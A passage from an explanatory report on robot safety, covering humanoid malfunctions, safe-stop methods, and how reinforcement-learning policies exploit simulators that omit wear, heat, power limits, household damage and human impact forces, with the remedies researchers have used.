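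At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, and engineers struggled to turn it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. A Mint columnist writes that engineers had to pin it to the floor to switch it off. A standing or walking policy might cause this thrashing if it kept running while the robot lay on its back, but no report establishes which policy was running or why the robot fell.

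Other cases are just as hard to classify. In March 2026, a Unitree robot swinging its arms at a show in Shaanxi hit a young boy in the face (Mint, *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*). In August, a running robot hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, and the company had not commented when Global Times published *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

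Videos alone cannot show whether an exploit caused any of these failures. They are also a poor way to judge how often humanoids fail, because people share the most spectacular failures. In a Wall Street Journal article from the summer of 2026, republished by Mint, manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. Few humanoids had worked near the public by then, so this is weak evidence about the risk in homes.

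### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

After almost any fault, a protective stop can cut power to an industrial arm and bring it to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls such machines "fail-passive" and notes that engineers can certify this kind of stop under existing standards. A balancing humanoid needs power to stay upright, so the same stop makes it fall. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on a working control policy. The paper calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

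The gap matters for failed exploits because the control policy may be the part that has gone wrong. If a robot lurches because its gait depended on a push from the floor that existed only in the simulator, its operator can cut the power and let it fall, or hand control to another policy. But a policy trained in the same simulator may rely on the same error.

A controlled stop also has to begin in time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines the states from which a particular fallback controller can still bring a robot to a low-risk condition. The researchers trained a monitor in simulation to recognise those states, then ran it on a real humanoid. The monitor can trigger the fallback before the robot leaves those states.

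*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains the stopping policy as well. In simulation, the policy brought a Unitree G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded movement, and failed from the other 6,500 or so. The starting states were deliberately unlike those in its training, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be lower, but the figure does not account for differences between simulation and a real robot.

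The Beijing robot needed the opposite response. Once a humanoid is on its back, cutting the power removes the danger from its limbs and can no longer make it fall. A good emergency stop would therefore keep an upright robot balanced and switch off one that is lying down. It would also have to work without a remote connection.

Manufacturers are also trying mechanical solutions. Neura Robotics' founder told the Wall Street Journal that after a fault such as a failed knee joint, its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself. That would not greatly reduce the energy of the fall, but it would keep the robot from toppling across a room. Dexmate builds its robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics, so the robots have a low centre of mass and can stay upright without power.

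Standards for balancing robots are still in development. Prather (2025), in *IEEE Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development*, finds that the existing standards framework does not suit humanoids, and MIT Technology Review reports that his study group regards stability as the main safety problem for humanoids. In May 2025, ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. It is now a committee draft.

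A performance standard for legged robots came sooner. By September 2026, ISO had published methods for testing how they walk on stairs and slopes and around obstacles (李, 2026, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*).

ISO 25785-1 will not cover household robots, even when it is complete. The draft applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it refers makers of consumer robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

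## Exploits that work but wear out or overload the robot

Standard simulators usually leave out wear, heat and battery limits, so a policy can earn reward with movements that wear out or overload the real robot. The damage can take from milliseconds to years to appear, depending on which limit the policy exceeds.

### Fatigue

Repeated loading eventually cracks a metal part, even if each load is far too small to break it. For the rolling bearings that support a joint's shafts, engineers estimate life with

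$$L_{10} = \left(\frac{C}{P}\right)^{p}$$

Here $L_{10}$ is the number of revolutions, in millions, that 90% of identical bearings will complete, $P$ is the load, and $C$ is a rating the manufacturer publishes. The exponent $p$ is 3 for ball bearings. Raising the load by 30% multiplies the life by $1/1.3^3$, or about 0.46, so a bearing that would have lasted five years lasts about two years and three months.

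A policy can get more reward from this if the reward favours speed. Without gravity and friction, the time a joint needs to swing from rest to rest through a fixed angle is inversely proportional to the square root of the torque, so 30% more torque shortens the swing by 12%. If the load on the bearing rises in proportion to the torque, the same increase shortens the bearing's life by 54%.

The life of gear teeth also follows a power law in load, but the exponent depends on the steel, its heat treatment and whether the tooth's surface pits or its root cracks. It is often well above 3. With an exponent of 6, chosen only for illustration, 30% more load would leave 21% of the life. In 1X's two published ratings for NEO's tendon drive, tripling the load cuts the rated life by a factor of 20, which implies an exponent of about 2.7, close to that of a ball bearing.

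The average load predicts this kind of wear poorly. Under a common approximation called Miner's rule, if a part would survive a million turns at some load, each turn at that load uses up a millionth of its life. If a policy makes 90% of its turns at the nominal load and 10% at three times that load, the average load is only 20% above nominal. But with an exponent of 3, the part wears 0.9 + 0.1 × 27 = 3.6 times as fast as it would at the nominal load, and the hard turns cause three quarters of the wear.

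Because fatigue takes months or years to show, engineers have to choose a remedy mostly by calculation. A hard cap on motor torque removes the largest loads that the motor produces, but not those from impacts. The usual penalty on squared torque grows too slowly, because 30% more torque raises the penalty by 69% but raises the wear on a ball bearing by 120%. If the reward adds up the penalties for all the joints, a policy can also wear out one joint to spare the rest. A termination rule helps little, because no single movement breaks anything.

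*RUL-Aware RRT* (2026) addresses the uneven wear with a motion planner rather than a learned policy. The planner estimates each joint's remaining useful life and shifts effort from the weaker joints to the healthier ones, which extended the remaining life of the joint closest to failure. Penalizing wear on the most worn joint, instead of the sum across joints, could give a learned policy a similar incentive.

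### Heat that builds up over minutes

Because a motor's torque is proportional to its current, the heat in its windings grows with the square of the torque. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, use this to model the neck motor of a walking robot snowman that Disney built:

$$\dot{T} = -\alpha\,(T - T_{\text{ambient}}) + \beta\,\tau^2$$

The first term represents cooling, which speeds up as the motor's temperature $T$ rises above its surroundings, and the second represents heating by the torque $\tau$. Under a steady torque, the temperature settles at $T_{\text{ambient}} + (\beta/\alpha)\,\tau^2$, so doubling the torque quadruples the eventual temperature rise.

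The snowman has a heavy head on a slim neck inside a costume. When it looked up and slowly turned its head, a policy trained without a temperature term heated the neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to save the motor. A second policy received the motor's temperature as an input and lost points for approaching 80 °C too fast. It repeated the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C over the final minute. As the motor got hot, this policy let the head sink towards level. The first policy's only advantage was a slightly more accurate pose.

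Leg motors heat up more slowly, so the problem is harder to catch in training. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Under their baseline policy, the robot walked in a crouch while carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second, and it shut down after 19 minutes. The policy's reward already penalised each joint's power use and any uneven spread of power between joints.

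A training episode lasts only seconds, which is too short for a gait's full effect on motor temperature to appear. By Ségas and colleagues' figures, 10 watts of extra heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but raises its final, steady temperature by about 20 degrees. They therefore based the penalty on this final temperature. Their thermal model calculates it for all twelve motors from the torques and joint speeds of roughly the last second, and the penalty depends mainly on the hottest motor.

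The resulting policy walked upright on straighter legs for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and the hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. It drew 142 watts instead of 244. Each policy made only one such run, but the gap is very large, and the baseline ran in a cooler room, which favored it.

Air flowing past a moving robot cools its motors, so the thermal model includes walking speed. Ségas and colleagues fed the model the commanded speed instead of the actual one to prevent reward hacking. Otherwise the policy could presumably have lowered its penalty by walking faster than commanded.

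A generic penalty on squared torque may provide much of the thermal penalty's benefit. In simulation with the same payload, the baseline's hottest motor would have settled at 131 °C. The strongest squared-torque penalty that still let policies learn to walk on all terrains lowered this to 80 °C, and the thermal penalty lowered it to 72 °C. Ségas and colleagues did not run the squared-torque policy on the robot. On simulated stairs, the thermal policy tracked its commanded speed 18–19% less accurately than the baseline, a difference of 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second, which is roughly what the baseline gained by overheating its motors.

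Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) had found much the same in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, using an older robot, the Unitree A1, with 3 kilograms on its back. The baseline policy overheated the front-left knee motor in about 7 minutes. A policy that received motor temperatures as input, and was penalized when hot motors kept heating, walked for more than 26 minutes until the battery ran out. In simulation, this policy too kept the robot's body higher, which reduced the torque needed to support the same weight.

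Qian and colleagues had to start many episodes with the motors already near their limit for the temperature penalty to have any effect within 20 seconds, the length of an episode. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance (2026)* notes that heavily weighted temperature penalties make the robot move cautiously even when its motors are cool. Its remedy is to train an ordinary walking policy first, then a second policy that adjusts the first one's commands according to the motors' thermal state.

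The best-supported way to limit heat that builds up over minutes is to penalize the policy for where the motor temperature is heading. A rule that ends the episode when a motor overheats would almost never trigger in a short episode that starts with cool motors. A hard torque cap works for an arm bolted to a bench, but Ségas and colleagues note that most such methods have been used on fixed or slow-moving machines, where capping the torque does not endanger balance.

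### A temperature model for short, hard efforts

Some tasks overload a motor within seconds. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid with steel hooks for hands to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Its shoulders and elbows work near their torque limit for several swings in a row. For each of these joints, the simulator keeps a number $I$ between 0 and 1 that stands in for the temperature of the motor's windings:

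$$I_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(I_t + \Delta t\left(\frac{\rho_t}{T_{\text{ch}}} - \frac{I_t}{T_{\text{leak}}}\right),\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

This is a leaky integrator. The load ratio $\rho$, which is the joint's torque divided by a stall torque of 40 newton-metres, raises the integrator's value at a rate set by the charging time $T_{\text{ch}}$ of 1 second. The value also decays at a rate set by the leak time $T_{\text{leak}}$ of 5 seconds, and the higher it is, the faster it decays.

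Under a steady load, the level settles where filling and draining balance, at

$$I_\infty = \rho\,\frac{T_{\text{leak}}}{T_{\text{ch}}} = 5\rho$$

This reaches 1, the top of the scale, when $\rho$ is 0.2. Any constant load above 20% of the stall torque (8 newton-metres) therefore fills the bucket eventually, because it fills the bucket faster than the bucket drains, even when nearly full. Solving the equation for a motor that starts cool gives the times in the table.

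| Constant load | Torque | Level it would settle at without the cap | Time to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of stall | 4 N·m | 0.5 | Never |
| 20% | 8 N·m | 1.0 | Approaches 1 but never quite reaches it |
| 30% | 12 N·m | 1.5 | 5.5 s |
| 50% | 20 N·m | 2.5 | 2.6 s |
| 100% | 40 N·m | 5.0 | 1.1 s |

The policy loses points whenever an arm joint's level exceeds 0.8. A constant load above 16% of the stall torque will eventually push it past that limit. The joint can still pull at full strength for almost a second without penalty if the policy then lets it recover. With no load, the level takes 3.5 seconds to fall from full to half.

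The model is a proxy for temperature, not a physical law. Its value rises at a rate proportional to torque, so one second at full torque adds as much as five seconds at 20%. Under the squared law, that one second would produce five times as much heat as the five seconds. Ongan and colleagues estimated the parameters from failures on the real robot, so the model is probably most reliable for the kind of effort that caused those failures.

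The robot completed the sequence in 14 of 15 hardware trials and failed once, when a hook did not advance to the next bar. SwingBot, the smaller bar-swinging humanoid whose shoulder motors weakened as they heated, had no thermal penalty. However, the two robots differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and Ongan and colleagues report no trials without the penalty.

### What heat does to a policy that ignores it

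Heat can lower a robot's success rate long before a motor shuts down or burns out. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a policy in simulation to lift an object and ran it, without further training, on a cheap five-jointed arm. They heated the joints by working the arm under load and ran 20 trials in each condition.

| Condition | Unchanged policy | With correction |
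|---|---|---|
| All joints below 45 °C | 100% | 100% |
| Shoulder above 50 °C | 75% | 85% |
| Shoulder and wrist above 50 °C | 70% | 85% |

The policy sent commands as before, but the hot joints carried them out differently. The drop from 20 successes to 15 is probably real, because if heat made no difference, all five failures would fall in the hot group only about 2% of the time. The further drop from 75% to 70% is a difference of one trial, which could easily be chance.

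This policy learned by imitating demonstrations, and the experimenters deliberately heated the arm, so no exploit was involved. But a physically valid exploit could heat the joints in the same way, and its return would start to fall only once they were hot. An engineer who ran 20 trials on a cool arm would not see the drop.

Sagar and Senanayake use a small network that reads each joint's temperature, current and voltage and adjusts the policy's commands to compensate. It gained only two and three trials, too few to be sure of an improvement. The network can also amplify commands, which heats a hot motor further. It may therefore restore the robot's return while adding to wear that nobody counts.

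### Battery voltage and braking

Electrical limits take effect much faster than thermal ones. If the battery's voltage sags too far under load, the robot's electronics shut down, which engineers call a brownout. This happened to Ongan and colleagues' humanoid when it jumped for the bar. The simulator had let all the motors draw high power at once, as if each had its own unlimited supply.

They then gave the simulated motors one shared battery. Its voltage starts at 51 volts and drops by 0.0375 volts for every newton-metre of torque, summed over all the joints, with a lag of about a tenth of a second. A total of 400 newton-metres would lower the voltage by 29%, to 36 volts, and the simulator would cut every motor's stall torque and top speed by the same proportion. The policy also lost points whenever the voltage fell below 40 volts.

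After these changes, the robot had no brownouts in any hardware trial. Its battery still dropped to 34.7 volts during one recorded jump, well into the penalised range, so the penalty discouraged deep sags but did not rule them out. The weaker motors acted as a hard limit. Ongan and colleagues added this limit and the penalty together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

A motor can also overload the robot's electronics when it slows a moving joint, because it then acts as a generator and sends current back into them. In a hard landing, both knee motors brake abruptly, and the surge can overheat parts or trip the circuits that protect them. A policy trained to copy an acrobat's movements may learn to land this way if stopping sharply matches the recorded motion better than sinking into a deep crouch.

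*OmniXtreme* dealt with this in a second stage of training, where a small network learned to correct the commands of an already trained policy for the Unitree G1. The simulator limits each motor's torque according to its speed, with separate limits for driving and braking. For the knee motor, the limits are 111 newton-metres when driving the joint and 131 when braking. Both are constant up to 14.5 radians per second, then fall linearly to zero at 22.7. The simulator also subtracts friction, which reduces the knee motor's torque by about 4.8 newton-metres at 10 radians per second.

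These limits describe the motor correctly but still allow dangerous braking. At 14.5 radians per second, 131 newton-metres of braking torque produces about 1,900 watts in one knee. *OmniXtreme* therefore adds its penalty on braking power above 150 watts. With a weight of 10, the penalty at 650 watts is 10 points per time step, twice the reward for following the motion perfectly.

The penalty encourages longer braking. Suppose a 35-kilogram humanoid drops half a metre and its knees alone absorb the 172 joules. If they absorb the energy evenly over a tenth of a second, each knee brakes at about 860 watts, and the total penalty over the five time steps is about 200 points. If they take three tenths of a second, each knee brakes at about 290 watts, and the total falls to about 22 points.

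The researchers added their changes one after another and tried three kinds of movement on the real robot at each stage.

| Movement | First-stage policy | Motor limits added | Wider domain randomization added | Braking penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed consistently | Unstable | Failed, mainly by tripping power protection | Stable |

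Hard limits were enough for flips, but the acrobatic movements, which involve high-speed landings, also needed the braking penalty. The table gives these results without trial counts. Because the changes were made in a fixed order, it also doesn't show what the penalty would have achieved alone. In the final tests, the full system succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts, including 12 of 15 at acrobatics. Most of the failures happened in hard landings, when a surge tripped the protection, although the same movements worked reliably in simulation.

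Such protection lets a task test detect an overload it might otherwise miss. The power cuts out within moments and the landing fails, whereas an unprotected robot might have completed the landing and passed the test despite damage to its electronics. The Go2's thermal shutdown likewise exposes overheating, but only if the test keeps the robot walking for 19 minutes.

### Joints that one impact could break

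A single overload can also break a joint, as happened with the soccer robot's knees and the hopper's sun gear. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) describes another likely case, from teaching a simulated Unitree G1 to fall safely. An early version rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, as people do, and the policy learned to hold its arms out straight and ram them into the ground.

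Shi and colleagues judged that the straight-armed fall was "likely breaking these joints in real-world deployment" and changed the reward. They based this on simulation and never tried the fall on a robot. Their prediction is plausible because a straight arm has little room to give way. Absorbing 100 joules over 1 centimetre takes an average force of 10,000 newtons. If the elbow bends enough to spread the stop over 10 centimetres, the average force drops to 1,000 newtons. The simulated joints could not break, so training did not push the policy to bend them.

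The new reward subtracted points for contact forces, especially on the head, torso and pelvis. It also penalized joints that slammed into the ends of their range or worked close to their maximum torque. Although it was not rewarded for bracing, the robot now fell onto bent arms that formed a triangle with the ground, and spread its legs to lower its body. In simulation, this produced smaller contact forces than going limp, holding a fixed pose or continuing to run the ordinary walking policy, though holding a fixed pose was slightly gentler on the joints' end stops.

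When a researcher pushed a real G1 over, the new policy braced in the same way, but Shi and colleagues show this only in pictures and video and give no measured forces. The evidence that their penalties protect the joints therefore comes from simulation. If they were right about the straight arms, the damage would have appeared within milliseconds of the first hard fall.

For this kind of harm, a termination rule like the one Kang and colleagues used for the hopper can add something that a penalty lacks. But it could backfire in Shi and colleagues' task, where every reward term subtracts points. Ending the episode at a violent impact would let the policy avoid all later penalties, so it might learn to hit the ground as hard as it could unless the rule also subtracted a large fixed amount.

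## Exploits that work but endanger people and household objects

A policy that overloads the robot's joints mostly means a repair for the owner. The same simulator omissions can also produce a policy that cracks plates, forces hinges or hits someone.

### Why a simulated kitchen rewards rough handling

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) note in *OOPSIEVERSE* that large household benchmarks define success purely by the goal. A program checks whether the drawer is closed or the cup is on the shelf, and engineers who also care about the condition of the cup have to add a term for it to the reward by hand. Without such a term, training tends to favour slamming, squeezing and reaching straight through space that a person might occupy.

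Slamming a drawer shut saves time, which raises the return if later rewards are discounted, even when the reward for closing the drawer is flat. Pushing a drawer 40 centimetres takes 0.4 seconds at 1 metre per second and 0.2 seconds at 2 metres per second. With 50 commands a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the faster push is rewarded ten steps sooner, which makes the reward's discounted value about 11% higher. The drawer also arrives with four times the kinetic energy, which the reward does not take into account.

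Squeezing pays because a dropped object loses the reward and a crushed one does not. If two fingertips hold an object of weight $W$ from opposite sides, and the friction coefficient is $c$, each fingertip must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{W}{2c}$$

A full glass weighing 400 grams needs about 4 newtons from each fingertip when the friction coefficient is 0.5, and about 20 newtons when it is 0.1. An engineer who randomizes friction over that range so that the policy can handle wet glasses may get a robot that grips every glass as though it were wet. Domain randomization can make this exploit worse unless the policy can sense slipping or the reward penalizes pressing too hard.

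A robot can earn more reward in simulation by reaching straight through occupied space, because the straight path is the shortest. If a person is leaning over the worktop, the robot might have to move its hand 80 centimetres around them instead of 60 centimetres directly, which takes a third longer at the same speed. In a simulated kitchen with no people, the robot never gets any reward for the detour. Adding scripted people can also train the wrong behaviour. If they always step back when the arm approaches, the policy isn't rewarded for waiting, and a real person who is looking the other way won't step back.

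### A simulator that keeps a damage score

Balaji and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built OopsieVerse to make some of this harm visible during training. It consists of DamageSim, a damage model that works with two existing household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, and OopsieBench, a set of tasks that test whether a robot can finish a job without breaking anything.

DamageSim gives every tracked object, and the robot itself, a *health* value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. It tracks each rigid part separately, and an object's health is that of its most damaged part. At every time step, the program subtracts any new damage:

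$$h(t) = h(t-1) - \sum_k d_k(t)$$

The sum covers mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. Health never recovers, so one bad knock early in an episode counts until the end.

For mechanical damage, the program takes each contact force on a part and splits it in two. The component along the part's acceleration, $F_\parallel$, represents impacts, such as a worktop stopping a falling plate. The remainder, $F_\perp$, represents sustained loads, such as a gripper squeezing a glass that isn't moving. The program combines the two into a single load $\varepsilon$ and converts it into damage:

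$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to impacts and to sustained loads. The part loses $\Lambda$ points of health for each unit of load above the threshold $\mathcal{E}$, and none below it.

The table gives some of the published settings. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming a pure impact on an undamaged object. The settings have no stated units, but the forces are presumably in newtons.

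| Object | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\mathcal{E}$ | $\Lambda$ | Impact that starts damage | Impact that destroys it in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 15 | 16 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 250 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 | 7,000 | 57,000 |

A coffee cup can survive several knocks, but a wineglass is almost always either intact or broken. The two grips used on the full glass would also give different results on a wineglass. Two fingertips pressing with 4 newtons each produce a load of 0.5 × 8 = 4, well under the threshold of 15. At 20 newtons each, the load is 20, and the excess of 5 removes 500 points, so the glass breaks at once.

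Thermal and fluid damage work the same way, but only in OmniGibson, because RoboCasa doesn't simulate heat or liquids. A laptop takes no damage from the first 20 simulated droplets, then loses 5 points per step for each additional droplet, so 40 droplets destroy it in a single step. The thermal rule covers heat from the surroundings, such as a lit fireplace, but not heat from the motors themselves.

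These rules are deliberately crude, and Balaji and colleagues describe them as approximations that users can adjust. Two of the simplifications matter for exploits. First, the threshold leaves out fatigue, so a robot could force a hinge a million times at just under the threshold without reducing the hinge's health. Second, the robot's own settings give impacts almost no weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a blow along the direction of acceleration has to exceed 7,000 newtons before it counts, so a policy that hammered the robot's gears, as the soccer robot's did, might not reduce the robot's health. The robot does lose health if it presses too hard on a surface. Under a sustained load of 100, it loses 6 points per step and runs out in 17 steps.

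DamageSim also tracks only objects and the robot, so a policy can lose points for chipping a vase but not for hitting a person. The formula could include a person, with a threshold for each body part, but the simulator would then need a body that moves and yields to force like a real one, and an engineer would have to decide how much force is acceptable.

### Tasks with a damaging shortcut

OopsieBench has 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa. Some appear in both, so there are 21 distinct designs. Most can be done in an easy way that risks damage or a safer way that takes more care. A robot can shove a cereal box onto a shelf and knock over the bottles already there, or slide it into the free space beside them. It can wipe a worktop so hard that it strains its own arm. Other tasks involve pouring water next to a laptop, putting a log on a lit fire and carrying breakfast on a tray.

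The clearest exploit came from a policy trained to put down a plate. The robot started with the plate above the worktop. At every step it lost points in proportion to the plate's distance from the target, and it got a large bonus for success. When Balaji and colleagues trained the policy on this reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, because falling was the quickest way down.

The incentive to drop the plate can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the plate starts 20 centimetres up, the penalty is one point per metre of height per step, and there are 20 steps a second. Lowering the plate at 25 centimetres per second loses about 1.6 points in total, and dropping it loses about 0.5. Both methods earn the bonus, so dropping the plate scores about one point higher, and training reinforces it.

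The simulator models gravity correctly, so a real plate would land in much the same place. If it broke, a person judging the trial would probably call it a failure, but a plate that only chipped would pass. The same policy could therefore fail with fine china and pass with stoneware.

Balaji and colleagues then subtracted damage from the reward:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

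With the weight $w$ set to 2, a policy trained from scratch put the plate down safely in more than 80% of attempts, compared with almost none before. The penalty is far larger than the point or so that dropping the plate can save. If the program applies the weight to the full 100-point scale, breaking the plate subtracts 200 points.

They also used the damage score to improve policies that had already learned from human demonstrations. One policy carried a cup of water and always reached the goal, but did so safely only 20% of the time. Further training raised this to 100%. In that task, an episode also ended with a large fixed penalty as soon as any object's health reached zero. Shelving the cereal box improved less, with safe completions rising from 13% to 33%. For that task, training changed only the random starting values that the finished policy used to generate its movements, which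 probably limited how much its behaviour could change.

### How often general-purpose models do damage

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, Nvidia's *vision-language-action model*. This is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They used the released version without training it on these tasks. The first four tasks in the table ran in OmniGibson and the others in RoboCasa.

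| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |

On the four RoboCasa tasks, GR00T finished 73% of attempts but only 18% without damage. π0, another vision-language-action model, finished 17.5% of attempts, none of them safely.

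In this experiment, any recorded damage disqualified an attempt, whereas in the others an attempt still counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95 out of 100. Some of GR00T's failures may therefore have involved only trivial damage, but when it opened the microwave door, the average health of the scene was about 34.

Unsuccessful attempts did damage too. In the counter-to-microwave task, every successful attempt was safe, yet average health across all attempts was only 29. If health stayed at 100 in the fifth of attempts that succeeded, it must have averaged about 12 in the rest. A benchmark that measures damage only in successful attempts would miss most of the harm in this task.

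The runs in which GR00T completed the task but caused damage show that a completion rate is weak evidence of safety. They are not simulator exploits in the strict sense, because nobody trained GR00T to maximise a return in these simulators.

### What happened on a real arm

The hardware experiment compared two policies trained on demonstrations by people steering a simulated robot. The first learned from operators who saw only ordinary video. For the second, Balaji and colleagues took all the demonstrations, including some from operators who could watch the health values, and discarded every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. They then ran both policies without retraining on a Franka Panda, a common research arm. Each policy had ten attempts at shelving a cereal box and ten at pouring water near a laptop.

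| Outcome in 20 trials | First policy | Policy trained on filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 | 15 |
| Completed it safely | 1 | 13 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 | 3 |

The first policy finished the job about as often as the second, so a test of task completion alone would have rated them about equal. But the first policy harmed or endangered something in 13 of its 14 successes. For example, it spilled water on the laptop or pushed over a fragile bottle. If the two policies were equally safe, a difference of at least 12 unsafe trials would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

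The arm had no health readings, so the researchers judged safety by eye, which could reveal a toppled bottle but not a hairline crack. The first policy had copied careless demonstrations rather than finding a shortcut through reinforcement learning, and nobody ran the plate-dropping policy on hardware. The experiment is good evidence that damage in this simulator predicts damage in a real room, but it does not show how often reinforcement learning would find such behaviour and transfer it to a real robot.

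### How hard a moving arm hits a person

Safety engineers already have a simple model of impact force on people, from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. The specification includes several ways to keep workers safe, such as stopping the robot when someone comes near. Another, *power and force limiting*, allows contact that stays below set limits. Even then, engineers must keep contact to a minimum, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

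The model treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. Let $v$ be the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, $k$ the stiffness of the spring, $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ that of the robot. The energy available to compress the spring depends on the *reduced mass*

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{m_H} + \dfrac{1}{m_R}}$$

which is always smaller than either mass, because some of the motion continues after the impact. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all of this energy:

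$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{k\mu}$$

For the robot's mass, the specification uses half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. Take a home robot whose arm has 4 kilograms of moving parts and holds a 1-kilogram pan. Its effective mass is 2 + 1 = 3 kilograms. The specification gives an adult chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is then 2.79 kilograms, and

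$$F = v\sqrt{25{,}000 \times 2.79} \approx 264\,v$$

At 1 metre per second, the arm hits the chest with 264 newtons, just below the specification's limit of 280 for a brief impact. The table shows the same calculation for two other parts of the body.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Force limit | Force at 1 m/s | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 264 N | 1.06 m/s |
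| Hand or fingers | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 194 N | 1.45 m/s |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | 366 N | 0.18 m/s |

The limits for the chest and hand are twice as high for a brief impact as for sustained pressure. The specification does not allow a higher limit for brief impacts to the face, and it calls for preventing contact with the face wherever reasonably practicable.

Because force is proportional to speed, any time a policy saves by moving faster makes a collision harder. If the hand covers a distance $d$ in time $t$ at a steady speed, the force is

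$$F = \frac{d}{t}\sqrt{k\mu}$$

A 60-centimetre reach at 1 metre per second takes 0.6 seconds. Shortening it to 0.5 seconds raises the force on a chest in the way to 317 newtons, which is over the limit. At 0.3 seconds, the force is 528 newtons, double that of the 0.6-second reach. At 8 metres per second, the top hand speed that 1X lists for NEO, this hypothetical arm would hit with about 2,100 newtons. This isn't an estimate for NEO, because its real arm has a different mass and a soft covering, and the robot may never move that fast near people.

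Padding with a foam layer as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness, which would reduce the force by only 29%. The arm could then move at 1.5 metres per second instead of about 1.06. The foam would have to compress by 11 millimetres at 280 newtons without reaching its limit.

The formula assumes that the body can move away. A finger caught between a drawer and its frame cannot, so its small mass no longer limits the force, and the reduced mass rises from 0.5 kilograms to the robot's full 3. At 1 metre per second, this increases the force from 194 to 474 newtons. If the finger stays trapped, the stricter limit of 140 newtons for sustained force applies. The drawer-closing policy gained its extra 11% from this same movement. The formula also does not account for pressure, which the specification limits separately. The rim of a pan exerts more pressure than a padded palm would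 because it concentrates the same force on a much smaller area.

As with slammed drawers, limiting motor torque doesn't by itself prevent hard impacts. Limiting hand speed near people controls the force of impact more directly, but the robot then has to detect them.

### Which limits apply in a home

The numerical limits above apply to factories. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that in February 2025 ISO published new editions of ISO 10218-1, for industrial robots, and ISO 10218-2, for the installations that use them. The revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report, and the rules for contact between workers and robots are now in ISO 10218-2:2025. Both parts of ISO 10218 cover only industrial environments, according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

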